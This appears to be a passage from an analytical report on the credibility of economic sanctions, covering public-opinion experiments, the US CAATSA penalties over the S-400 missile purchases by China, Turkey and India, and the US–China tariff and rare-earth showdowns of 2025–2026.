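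These experiments do not settle whether people would pay more to coerce an adversary than an ally, a question that matters for Drezner's paradox. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) sets out a plan to measure how much Americans would pay for coercion against China and against Canada, and whether calling the measures sanctions or tariffs changes the answer. Outside the West, Zarpli (2024), in *To sanction or not to sanction*, asked people in Turkey about sanctioning China for its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority with ethnic ties to Turks. The results partly supported the expectation that economic interests and shared identity both affect support for sanctions.

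### Support since 2022

Sanctions on Russia kept majority support in most of Europe after prices rose, even though a brief mention of higher prices can greatly reduce support in survey experiments. By mid-2022 nearly three in five Germans expected bad financial times over the next year, up from 43 percent in February, but Morning Consult's *Despite Financial Woes, Germans' Support for Energy Sanctions Is Steady* found no matching fall in support for energy sanctions. *How polarised is support for Ukraine across Europe?* (Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) used EU surveys of more than 185,000 people between April 2022 and October 2024 and found that support for sanctions declined, most sharply on the far right, but stayed high overall.

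The difference may be partly because participants in the experiments are told plainly that sanctions cause the cost. Someone with a high heating bill in 2022 could blame Russia, the energy companies or their own government instead. Many European governments also subsidised energy bills, so households did not bear the full increase. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how quickly support falls in practice, at least while people have someone else to blame.

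Lehne and Zhuang linked rising prices to a different effect, greater partisan division over sanctions. They measured how far support among people at each point on the left–right scale differed from the national average. In October 2024 the average difference was about 8 percentage points in France and Greece, and 2.5 in Sweden. It tended to be larger where prices had risen faster since 2022, while disagreement over humanitarian aid was unrelated to inflation. This comparison of 27 countries cannot prove that inflation caused the division, and the measure would miss a fall in support that was equal across the political spectrum.

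Political division can weaken a threat of sanctions even when most voters support them. If all the main parties back sanctions, as they did in Sweden's 2022 election, the target gains little by waiting for a new government. In France, the far-right National Rally campaigned for an alliance with Russia on certain issues, so Moscow had more reason to wait. Lehne and Zhuang found that disagreement over sanctions increased slightly around elections.

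American polls after the invasion showed similarly strong support, though their wording probably inflated it. A Marist poll in March 2022 found 83 percent in favour of sanctions. Most such polls asked about costs only after people had said whether they supported sanctions, and people who have just said yes may not want to change their answer. By 2024, 47 percent of Republicans thought the United States was giving Ukraine too much support, up from 9 percent just after the invasion. Yet sanctions divided Americans less than military aid did, according to Pew Research Center's *Broad public support for maintaining sanctions on Russia* (2024).

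### Whether voters punish a retreat

Public promises make a threat more credible only if voters punish leaders for breaking them. In a 2007 experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened military force and backed down than of one who stayed out. In the sanctions experiments described here, people answered questions about measures that a government had proposed or imposed, so the results do not measure the penalty for abandoning a threat of sanctions.

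*Punishment Among Allies* comes closer. Its two experiments in Germany and the Netherlands tested how public attitudes change when the European Union does or does not enforce its rules by sanctioning its own members. People's preference for sanctions depended strongly on whether they expected them to work. But the EU can ignore a violation without breaking a promise to punish it, and voters cannot remove the EU as they can a president.

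Leaders do not seem to gain much popularity by imposing sanctions, either. *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes research on public reactions to all the sanctions that American presidents imposed from 1978 to 2005. Voters could still penalize leaders for backing down, since they might take firmness for granted but resent a broken promise.

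The penalty for backing down probably shrinks as sanctions become more expensive. Suppose a president loses 10 points of approval for breaking a promise to impose sanctions, but regains some of them from voters who are relieved to avoid the sanctions. That relief might restore 2 points if the sanctions were cheap and 8 if they were expensive, so the net loss would fall from 8 points to 2. In the earlier arithmetic, the loss from backing down (b) did not depend on the sender's cost (c_S). If voters react this way, a higher cost weakens a threat both by making sanctions less attractive and by making a retreat easier to defend.

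### From opinion to policy

A serious conflict with a major economy would impose far higher costs than these experiments tested. Even 55,000 lost jobs are only about 0.04 percent of American employment. People also answered within minutes, whereas a real disruption could last for years. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko note that they measured only short-run effects. The European surveys followed opinion for longer, but during a crisis in which Europe could still buy most of what it needed elsewhere at a higher price.

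Average opinion is also a poor guide to how the industries that would bear most of the loss will react. If sanctions cost every household a few dollars and one industry half its sales, the industry has much more reason to lobby than the households do. Under Heinrich and colleagues' formula, losing the 100,000 jobs at risk in the 1990s dispute over China's trade status would lower average support by only about 0.45 points more than losing 10,000 would. The difference would have mattered far more to the companies that expected to lose the trade.

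Heinrich and colleagues assume that democratic leaders try to satisfy public opinion. Governments that do not depend on competitive elections can impose unpopular sanctions or refuse popular ones, and a coalition may need some of these governments. For example, surveys of Germans and Americans could not have shown whether China would join the sanctions on Iran.

None of these studies asked about sanctions over AI. An invasion has visible victims, while the forbidden training of an AI model might have none at the time, and sanctions might deprive people of a service they use every day. The existing experiments suggest that voters would be more willing to accept that loss if they believed the sanctions would prevent further violations. Voters would have to judge for themselves whether the sanctions would work, though much of the evidence might be technical or secret.

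## Turkey, India and China after buying the same Russian missiles

American policy towards buyers of the S-400 is unusually close to a survey experiment with real states. The S-400 is a Russian air-defence system whose longest-range missiles can hit aircraft up to 400 kilometres away. China, Turkey and India all bought it, and all three faced possible penalties under the same American law. The United States applied that law to China about eight months after the first deliveries and to Turkey after seventeen months, but has never applied it to India.

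### What the law requires

Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) almost unanimously in the summer of 2017. Section 231 is meant to cut Russia's income from arms sales by threatening its customers. It requires the president to impose contingent sanctions on anyone who knowingly makes a "significant transaction" with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors.

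The president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The mildest include refusing support from the US Export-Import Bank and opposing loans to the buyer at institutions such as the World Bank. The harshest penalties shut the buyer out of the American banking system and freeze its property. A president can therefore satisfy the law by choosing five of the milder penalties, which would reduce US trade very little.

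The section is worded as mandatory, but a president can avoid imposing penalties in two ways. Penalties follow only after the president determines that a significant transaction took place, and the law neither defines "significant" nor sets a deadline for deciding. The president can also grant a waiver, but the original version required certifying that Russia was making significant efforts to reduce its cyber intrusions, which would have been hard to defend in 2018. Defence Secretary James Mattis warned senators that the law would hurt countries trying to move away from Russian weapons, including India and Vietnam.

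Congress added a second waiver that August. To use it, the president must certify, among other things, that the purchase will not endanger an alliance or significantly increase the risk to American defence systems. The buyer must also be reducing its reliance on Russian arms or helping the United States with other critical security matters. India could plausibly meet these conditions, but Turkey, a NATO member waiting for American stealth fighters, would have found it much harder.

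### Three purchases

| | China | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2014 | 2017 | October 2018 |
| Reported value | About $3 billion | About $2.5 billion | About $5.4 billion |
| First deliveries | Early 2018 | July 2019 | Late 2021 |
| Penalties under section 231 | September 2018 | December 2020 | None |
| Other American penalties for the purchase | None | Removal from the F-35 programme, July 2019 | None |

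On 20 September 2018 the State Department sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for China's armed forces, and its director, Li Shangfu. It cited the purchase of ten Russian fighter aircraft as well as the missiles. The sanctions denied the Chinese department American export licences, foreign exchange and banking, and froze any property it had under American jurisdiction. They also barred Li from receiving a visa. The United States had stopped selling arms to China in 1989, so the Chinese department had little American business to lose. American officials said the measures were aimed at Russia.

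China responded by recalling its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponing military talks. It also kept the missiles and took delivery of a second set. When Li became defence minister in 2023, China refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions on Li remained. The United States had lost almost no trade over the sanctions, but nearly five years after it imposed them, they prevented a meeting it wanted.

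Turkey had far more to lose. It was a partner in the F-35, the stealth fighter that the United States developed with its allies, and planned to buy about 100. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would let Russia gather information on the jet. The United States offered to sell Turkey Patriot missiles instead, and in June 2019 the acting defence secretary gave it until 31 July to cancel the Russian purchase or lose its place in the F-35 programme. Although the demand and the penalty were clear, Turkey accepted the first Russian parts on 12 July. The White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later.

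Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump's push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) reports that Washington halted the purchase of six jets, for which Turkey had paid roughly $1.7 billion. Turkish companies also lost parts contracts that the Pentagon valued at about $9 billion over the life of the programme. Moving that work elsewhere cost the United States an estimated $500 million to $600 million.

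Turkey had better reason to doubt that the CAATSA penalties would follow. In late June 2019 President Trump said publicly that the Obama administration had treated Turkey unfairly over the Patriot missiles. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said after their meeting that there would be no sanctions. Trump then delayed them for seventeen months. In December 2020 Congress passed, by veto-proof majorities, a defence bill that would require him to impose them within 30 days of its becoming law. The State Department imposed the sanctions three days after the Senate vote.

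The penalties fell on the Presidency of Defence Industries, Turkey's arms procurement agency, and left the wider economy untouched. The United States barred new export licences and Export-Import Bank support for the agency, and capped its loans from American banks at $10 million a year. It also committed to opposing international loans that would benefit the agency. Finally, it froze the assets of the agency's head and three other officials and restricted their travel.

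India signed its contract on 5 October 2018, about two weeks after the sanctions on China. It was the only one of the three to sign after seeing the United States enforce the law, and its order was the largest. It had received three of its five squadrons by 2024, and Russia's war in Ukraine delayed the other two. Successive US administrations neither penalised India nor gave it a waiver. In April 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the government had not yet decided whether to do either.

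India escaped penalties because presidents never made the determination that would have triggered them. Congress did not exempt India, though many people believe it did. In July 2022 the House of Representatives adopted an amendment by Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that urged the president to grant a waiver. The amendment would not have created an exemption, and the final defence law left it out.

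### Why the penalties differed

Lost trade is a poor explanation for why the United States did not sanction India. The president could have chosen mild penalties like those later imposed on Turkey, which would have left ordinary trade with India alone. If the expected harm to the United States mattered, it was mostly political. Indian governments have long resented American pressure over their ties with Russia, and even token sanctions on the defence ministry could have damaged military cooperation and future arms sales.

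The United States wanted that cooperation because of China. India shares a disputed border with China and belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Khanna argued for his amendment on the grounds that India needed its Russian weapons to defend itself against China. This explanation fits the contrast between India and China well, since sanctions on China's procurement department did not weaken any coalition the United States was trying to build.

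Strategic value explains Turkey's case less well, because Turkey was valuable too. It has one of NATO's largest armies and controls the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Washington may have cared more about China than about Turkey's region, but it may also have expected Turkey to stay in NATO regardless. A partner outside an alliance, such as India, can more easily threaten to distance itself.

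India's value as a partner has not protected it from all American penalties. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The tariff did much more economic harm than five mild CAATSA penalties would have, and it also cost American importers more. India's exemption over the missiles was therefore a choice particular presidents made about one issue, and other states could not safely treat it as a general rule.

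Turkey lost the F-35s it had ordered because the Russian missiles posed a technical risk to the jets. China and India had no F-35s on order. The risk also made the threat to remove Turkey from the program more credible. As in Kustra's model, the United States gained something by carrying out the threat even if Turkey kept the missiles, because F-35s would not fly regularly within range of a Russian radar.

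But the risk to the F-35 cannot explain the sanctions of December 2020. Turkey had already been out of the F-35 programme for more than a year, and restricting loans to its procurement agency did not protect any aircraft. American officials have not applied the argument consistently either. In February 2025 Trump spoke of eventually supplying F-35s to India, which was already operating the S-400.

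Action by Congress best explains the timing of those sanctions. The general law of 2017 had let Trump postpone a decision about Turkey, just as it let him and his successors postpone one about India. The bill of December 2020 ended that discretion over Turkey by naming the country, the purchase and the deadline. Members of Congress already had reasons to treat the two buyers differently, including India's usefulness against China and Turkey's quarrels with Greece and Israel, and the bill turned those preferences into a commitment.

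Three cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, because several factors occurred together. Turkey, for example, was the only buyer that endangered the F-35 and the only one Congress singled out by name. But the comparison does show that similar purchases under one supposedly automatic law produced very different results, which suggests that statutory wording alone may not make a threat believable.

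### Turkey's offer to give up the missiles

Two American laws set the terms for ending the dispute. The defence act for 2020 forbids any transfer of F-35s to Turkey until the secretaries of defence and state certify that Turkey no longer has the S-400 or related equipment. Turkey must also give credible assurances that it will not acquire the system again. The act that forced the sanctions sets similar conditions for ending them, so switching the missiles off or putting them in storage would not be enough.

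At the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 July 2026, Trump said he would lift the sanctions on Turkey and might sell it F-35 jets (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). "We don't want to sanction friends," he said, according to *Trump Promised Erdogan the F-35 But the Law Says No* (2026). A target hearing this could reasonably have concluded that it would get what it wanted and keep the missiles.

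The State Department took a stricter line two weeks later. In a letter sent to a member of Congress on Trump's behalf, it listed the legal conditions for receiving the jets and wrote that Turkey "has not yet met these conditions", according to The Jerusalem Post's *State Dept. letter, Turkey does not meet legal requirements to receive F-35*. The letter did not suggest that friendship between the two presidents could substitute for removing the missiles.

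Turkey was already looking for a way to remove the missiles. Today.az's *Kremlin* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Turkey had asked Russia to approve their transfer to a third country and that the Turkish foreign minister had raised the idea with Vladimir Putin in June. The batteries were reportedly in storage. The Kremlin confirmed in July that the two governments were discussing the matter. At the end of September, its spokesman still said only that "work is ongoing", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kremlin*.

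The clearest Turkish commitment came after Defence Minister Yaşar Güler met his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, at the Pentagon on 30 November. Güler said Turkey was ready to give up the missiles and the decision was final, according to TGRT Haber's *Türkiye'den S-400 hamlesi! Bakan Güler kesin kararı açıkladı* (2026). He added that Turkey had made the decision some time earlier, according to Samanyolu Haber's *Yıllarca 'taviz yok' denilen S-400'lerde tarihi U dönüşü* (2026).

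Trump went further the next day, telling reporters, "So they've agreed to get rid of the 400", and promising that Turkey would get the F-35s (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Abdalla (2026), in *Trump says Turkey will give up Russian S-400s*, described a return to the F-35 programme as a potential breakthrough. But the Pentagon insisted on verifying that the missiles had left Turkey before releasing any aircraft, according to Bianet's *Trump* (2026).

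By 3 December the two governments had announced little more than an intention. Neither had named a country that would take the missiles. Greek newspapers suggested Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, but the Greek defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied it, according to Son Dakika's *F-35 ve CAATSA yaptırımları Haber Dosyası* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials* reported that talks on lifting the CAATSA sanctions would continue, according to Turkish defence officials, so those sanctions were still in force. There was no report that Turkey had shipped out a battery or received a jet.

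Turkey must also worry whether the United States will honor a deal. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Güler wanted to finish before then. Lawmakers from both parties opposed any deal that would let Turkey keep the missiles, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). Some have doubts even about a transfer. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, thought that Turkey's return to the F-35 program could benefit both countries, but said in July that senators still had questions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US senators say Türkiye's F-35 return would benefit NATO*.

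The laws that made the penalty hard to abandon do not guarantee a reward for removing the missiles. If the two secretaries certify that the missiles are gone, the president may sell the jets but does not have to, and Congress can try to block the sale. A staged exchange would help, with an agreed date for lifting the sanctions and a signed aircraft contract that takes effect once inspectors confirm the removal.

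### Whether a concession would support Drezner

If Turkey does give up the missiles, Drezner's theory will seem to have passed a test. The United States sanctioned China, an adversary, and later Turkey, an ally, over the same weapons, and only Turkey will have given way. China kept its missiles and received more of them, as one would expect of a state that feared future disputes with Washington.

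But Turkey had more to lose from the American threats than China did. China's procurement department lost access to a market it hardly used, while Turkey lost a fighter it had helped build and partly paid for. An ally usually has more to lose than an adversary because it receives more from the sender. Turkey's c_T was therefore much higher, so it could concede more than China even if both governments had the same conflict expectations.

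The timing also fits the theory poorly, because Drezner expects most successes to come at the threat stage, but Turkey defied a precise threat in 2019 and held out for seven years. A defender of the theory could reply that Turkey was then an ally in name only. Turkey and the United States had quarrelled over American support for Kurdish fighters in Syria and over a cleric in Pennsylvania whom Turkey blamed for the attempted coup of 2016. In 2018 the United States had imposed sanctions on two Turkish ministers and raised tariffs over Turkey's detention of an American pastor.

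Relations had improved a great deal by 2026. If both governments expected fewer disputes by then, conflict expectations would explain both the refusal and the later offer. Formal alliance cannot explain the change, since Turkey was in NATO throughout. This account is reasonable, but, as with Israel and Denmark, it needs evidence of what the two governments expected before the outcome was known.

Turkey's desire for the F-35 is a simpler explanation. The sanctions had been in force since 2020, so they cannot by themselves explain why Turkey moved in 2026. By then a sale seemed more likely, because Trump had been hinting at one since 2025. Turkey also had more reason to want the jets, since Greece had ordered them and Israel was already flying them. The missiles mattered less to Turkey because it had put them in storage and was developing its own long-range air defences.

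As a hypothetical example of how the two pressures could combine, suppose that keeping the missiles is worth 3 to Turkey, ending the procurement sanctions is worth 2, and the jets are worth 5. Turkey would not give up the missiles just to end the sanctions, but it would give them up for the jets even if the sanctions stayed. If the jets were worth only 2, Turkey would give up the missiles only in exchange for both. Turkish officials ask for both, as they would in either case, so their statements are not evidence of which matters more.

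Whether the jets count as a threat or a reward depends on the starting point. In 2019 Turkey had a place in the programme, so taking it away was coercion under Drezner's definition, and offering to restore it is a promise to end the punishment. If the starting point is 2026, a new sale of aircraft that Turkey has never operated looks more like an inducement. Verdier's model doesn't require this distinction, because in it the target weighs the reward and the sanction together.

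Under either label, the United States had leverage because Turkey badly wanted a product it could not buy from anyone else, and the United States had its own reasons for withholding it. It also helped that Turkey could reverse the purchase. Turkey can ship the missiles to another country and call this its own decision, which makes conceding less humiliating. Still, the deterrent threat had failed, and Russia had received payment for the missiles years before.

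### What other buyers concluded

Several states kept worrying about section 231 after India signed its missile contract without being punished, which suggests that India's treatment did not destroy the threat's credibility. Indonesia signed a contract in 2018 for eleven Russian Su-35 fighters worth about $1.1 billion, then abandoned the plan in 2021 and turned to French and American aircraft. The Philippines cancelled an order for sixteen Russian helicopters in 2022, and its officials cited the danger of American sanctions.

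These cases are evidence that the threat still worked on smaller buyers, though they also faced other pressures. Indonesia had trouble arranging payment, and by the time the Philippines cancelled, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made any dealings with its arms industry riskier. As early as January 2018, the State Department claimed that foreign governments had given up planned Russian purchases worth several billion dollars because of the law. It did not name all of these governments, so outsiders could not check how many had seriously meant to buy.

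The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russian arms exports were 64 percent lower in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019. The decline began before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot be the only cause. But China was also learning to make weapons it used to buy from Russia, and India was buying more from France, Israel and the United States, so the overall decline does not show how much CAATSA contributed.

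No study isolates the effect of India's exemption, but the known cases suggest that buyers gave more weight to their own circumstances than to India's precedent. Indonesia and the Philippines could not count on being as useful to the United States against China as India was. Russia's larger customers could more easily risk sanctions. In 2022 Senator Marco Rubio called for sanctions on Algeria, one of Russia's biggest arms buyers, but the Biden administration did not impose them.

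## The United States and China as each other's economic hostages, 2025–2026

A complete break in trade between the United States and China would hurt both so badly that neither government can credibly threaten to cause one on purpose. In 2025, both governments instead took smaller steps that made a break more likely, an approach similar to one Thomas Schelling described during the Cold War for dealing with this problem.

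### Threatening a risk

In "The Manipulation of Risk", another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would fall. But either can get the other to give in by moving closer to the edge, where loose ground or a gust of wind might take them both over. Strategists call this *brinkmanship*, which means pressuring an opponent by raising a risk that both sides share.

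Suppose that each country would lose 100 from a break, and that one of them would lose 8 by giving way in the current dispute. That country would never cause a break to avoid losing 8. But an 8 percent chance of a break means an average loss of 8 (0.08 × 100), the same as giving way, so it will accept any smaller risk if that is enough to win. A rival that would lose 12 by giving way will accept a risk of up to 12 percent, so it can outlast the first country. If both governments know these numbers, the one with less at stake gives way at once and neither runs any risk. The danger arises when each believes that the other is closer to its limit.

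A government's limit is its stake divided by what it would lose from a break. If the rival would lose 200 instead of 100, its limit would halve to 6 percent and it would give way first. A government can therefore win either because it cares more about the dispute or because it has less to lose from a break.

These limits apply only to risks that lie ahead. Suppose that each new step carries a 2 percent risk of a break. After five steps the two governments have run a risk of almost 10 percent, but if no break has happened, that risk has passed. The government with 8 at stake will take one more step before conceding if it sees at least a 23 percent chance that its rival will give way. The one with 12 at stake needs only a 15 percent chance. Both can therefore end up running more total risk than either would have accepted at the start.

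The risk in a nuclear crisis comes from accidents and misjudgements, while the risk in a trade dispute is that factories run out of a vital part, investors panic, or a leader makes promises that rule out a retreat. Trade measures also cost money from the first day, even if trade relations never break down, so the contest is partly about which side can bear the losses longer.

Each country had something the other needed. Feffer (2026), in *The Dawn of a New Cold War*, sums this up as Chinese minerals against American chips. China refines nearly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, aircraft and weapons. Besides chips, the United States could withhold chemicals and aircraft engines, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named in September 2025 as its main leverage.

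### Tariffs and rare earths, April to August 2025

By March 2025 President Trump had put a 20 percent tariff on all Chinese goods and demanded that China stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. On 2 April he announced a further 34 percent as part of worldwide tariffs meant to shrink the trade deficit and bring manufacturing back. China wanted the new tariffs withdrawn, and two days later it matched them and restricted exports of some rare earths and magnets. The two governments then raised their tariffs in step, as Oman Observer's *Timeline-Trump's trade war with China in 2025* (2025) records.

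| Date in 2025 | American tariff, on top of the 20% over fentanyl | Chinese tariff in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 April | 34% | 34% |
| 8–9 April | 84% | 84% |
| 9–11 April | 125% | 125% |
| 12 May, after talks in Geneva | 10% | 10% |

When tariffs peaked in April, many goods were no longer worth shipping, so further increases would have changed little. China said it would ignore any further increases, which it called a "numbers game with tariffs". A month later, both sides cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days.

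The costs had appeared quickly. Investors sold American stocks and dollars, and importers' costs rose, according to the German broadcaster DW. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan warned that shortages of Chinese materials could stop production, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its exports elsewhere grew enough to push its total trade surplus above $1 trillion, which made the loss easier to absorb.

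Trump had started the April round with demands, and he suspended most of the new tariff without China having met them, so the outcome was less even than the equal tariff cuts make it look. But China did not get the fentanyl tariff removed either.

China also kept its new leverage. It had promised in Geneva to remove the non-tariff measures it had adopted since 2 April, but at the end of May Trump accused it of still holding back minerals. China denied this and complained about American restrictions. The United States had just announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas and had ordered some companies to stop shipping goods to China. The two governments reached another agreement in London in June, and some Chinese magnet producers began to receive export licences about ten weeks after the controls started.

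In August the United States made a different kind of concession by trading a national security restriction for rare earths. As part of the talks on those metals, it began to license sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip it had blocked in April.

### The showdown of October 2025

On 9 October, three weeks before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Five more of them would need export licences from 8 November. Chatham House's *China’s new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) reports that the rules also covered the technology for mining and processing rare earths. Foreign companies would need China's permission to sell products made elsewhere containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Baskaran's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025)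 judged that this strengthened China's position before the summit.

China set no single condition for withdrawing the controls, but it had recent grievances. In late September the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its blacklists. It was also about to charge special port fees on Chinese ships.

Trump replied on 10 October by announcing an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November. He also threatened to restrict aircraft parts. He said there was no reason to meet Xi but did not cancel the meeting, and by 13 October Bessent was saying it was still on track. The threat therefore came with an obvious way out, which made a break less likely but also gave China less reason to fear one.

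The leaders agreed to a truce on 30 October, three weeks after China's announcement and two days before the American tariff was due to start. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10% and kept most of the April tariff suspended | Suspended its tariffs of up to 15% on farm goods, but kept 10% on American goods generally |
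| Export controls | Suspended the rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms for a year | Suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals |
| Shipping | Suspended its port fees for a year | Suspended its own fees and lifted related sanctions |
| Other | Extended some existing tariff exemptions | Promised to curb fentanyl ingredients and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 |

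The October threats cost far less than the April tariffs because both governments backed down before their largest measures took effect. The exception was the port fees, which both countries began charging on 14 October.

Each side mostly reversed its own recent measures. China dropped controls it had announced three weeks earlier and resumed buying soybeans, after cutting its purchases so sharply that Trump called it a negotiating tactic. The United States dropped a tariff that had never taken effect, but also suspended the affiliates rule, which was meant to keep sensitive technology from blacklisted firms. China therefore seems to have gained more in October, although the new American tariffs remained at 20 percent and the new Chinese tariffs at 10 percent.

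Trump said the rare-earth question had been settled, but the trade figures showed otherwise. CSIS reports that China exported 17 tons of yttrium, a metal used to protect aircraft engines from heat, to the United States between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. In November 2025, when the truce took effect, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 percent lower. American tariffs and a search for other suppliers may explain some of this difference. But as long as China decides who gets a licence, it can keep up some pressure without openly breaking the truce.

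### Calibrated retaliation in June 2026

In June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of firms that it says support China's military. China retaliated on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barring its government agencies from buying the products of 46 American firms.

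*China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) quotes analysts who thought China designed the measures to avoid escalation. The 46 firms included parts of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which American law already barred from selling weapons to China. The ten companies bought little from China, and China did not target Nvidia or other large chipmakers. The dispute therefore cost both countries very little and probably added little to the risk of a break between them.

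China's choice of targets was more pointed. Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, were central to the American effort to produce rare earths without China, and the US government owned shares in both. Hurting them would help preserve China's leverage, though their limited reliance on China reduced the harm it could do. China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* had predicted this more targeted use of the controls.

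China presented the measures as a direct response to the Pentagon's list and set no deadline for removing anyone from it. The measures do not seem to have changed American policy. When China extended the truce in November, it kept its older measures against 27 American companies suspended but did not lift the June measures.

### What happened when the truce was due to expire

The truce ran until 10 November 2026. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that China's suspended export controls would return automatically if the two governments did nothing. Such an expiry date resembles the loose ground in Schelling's example, because the danger can return without either government deciding to attack. The deadline also gives both governments a reason to keep talking.

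On 23 September, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce. He left open whether a larger deal would follow, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). After the summit, the two sides proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods but had not completed them by November.

The United States issued the formal notices on 6 November and China followed on 9 November, one day before the deadline. China kept a 24 percent tariff suspended and extended its waivers for critical minerals, among other measures, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule and the port fees, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The extensions gave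 both governments two more months without requiring new concessions.

American courts had ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not allow them, and his administration planned to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. China warned in its extension that it might adjust its own tariffs in response. The rulings also exposed a weakness in the original threats, since a target has another reason to wait if the sender's own courts may strike down the measures.

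Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American restriction on advanced AI chips took effect. The truce survived, but there was little sign of progress. As of early December, it was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and analysts expected the leaders to extend it again when they met in Miami later that month, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

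### Whether dependence keeps the peace

On one reading, mutual dependence stabilises the relationship. Each government escalated sharply and then backed down, within about a month in the spring of 2025 and three weeks in the autumn. They kept the truce for more than a year despite new quarrels over technology. The measures of June 2026 also fit this reading. Cold War strategists noticed that two states too frightened to start a major war may feel freer to fight minor ones. Similarly, China could punish ten American companies because neither side expected the quarrel to grow.

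Two showdowns are not much evidence of safety, however. If each had carried a 10 percent risk of a break, there would still have been an 81 percent chance that both ended peacefully. The same two leaders were also in charge throughout. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If he is even partly right, some of the stability will disappear when one of them leaves office.

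Using economic leverage also weakens it. CSIS argues that China's export controls backfired because they pushed the United States and its partners to develop other supplies, an effort backed by more than $7.3 billion of American government money by the spring of 2026. Developing those supplies will take years, since the United States produced only a third of the rare earths it used in 2025 and bought most of the rest from China.

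If these investments succeed, they could make the next showdown more dangerous. Suppose they reduce the American cost of a break from 100 to 60. A U.S. government with 8 at stake would then accept up to a 13 percent risk of a break instead of 8 percent, and could outlast a rival whose limit is 12 percent. The United States would be more likely to win, but both governments might run larger risks before one gave way. Ukraine's reduced trade with Russia had a similar effect in the simulation by Mayer and colleagues.

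### Whether endurance wins

Another interpretation is that mutual dependence favors the side that can withstand more economic harm. CSIS writes that Chinese controls have "repeatedly restrained" the American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The United States again allowed sales of an AI chip and suspended the affiliates rule, though it had treated both restrictions as security matters. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters in November 2026 that the United States had gained nothing strategically, while China had won a looser technology embargo and more leeway on Taiwan.

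China has also been slow to deliver what it promised. AsiaOne reports that China was on track to buy the soybeans but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China had learned to keep its promises step by step. This gives China something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher, but it may also make Washington doubt that China will deliver what it promises in return for future concessions.

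China did not simply win. It suspended its widest controls without getting the United States to abandon its limits on the most advanced chips, and it accepted higher new tariffs than it imposed.

China may have gained what it did because it found a measure that cost it little and cost the United States a lot, rather than because it could endure more. The tariffs of April 2025 affected hundreds of billions of dollars of trade and hurt buyers and sellers in both countries. China's rare-earth controls affected a much smaller trade, but a missing magnet can stop a factory that makes cars worth thousands of times as much. Drezner's model predicts that even an adversary will make moderate concessions to a threat like that. If this explanation is right, China's advantage should shrink as soon as the United States can buy magnets elsewhere, regardless of how much pain either country can tolerate.

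The two readings are compatible because they explain different things. Mutual dependence seems to have limited how far the two governments would escalate, while the costs of particular measures affected the terms on which they stopped.

### A threat over a serious breach

If dependence mainly keeps the peace, a state that commits a serious breach can expect limited punishment. The other side would not cut off trade, and might choose measures like those of June 2026, which express anger but cost little. A threat to end all trade would not be credible, so it would not deter a government that hoped to gain a lot from the breach.

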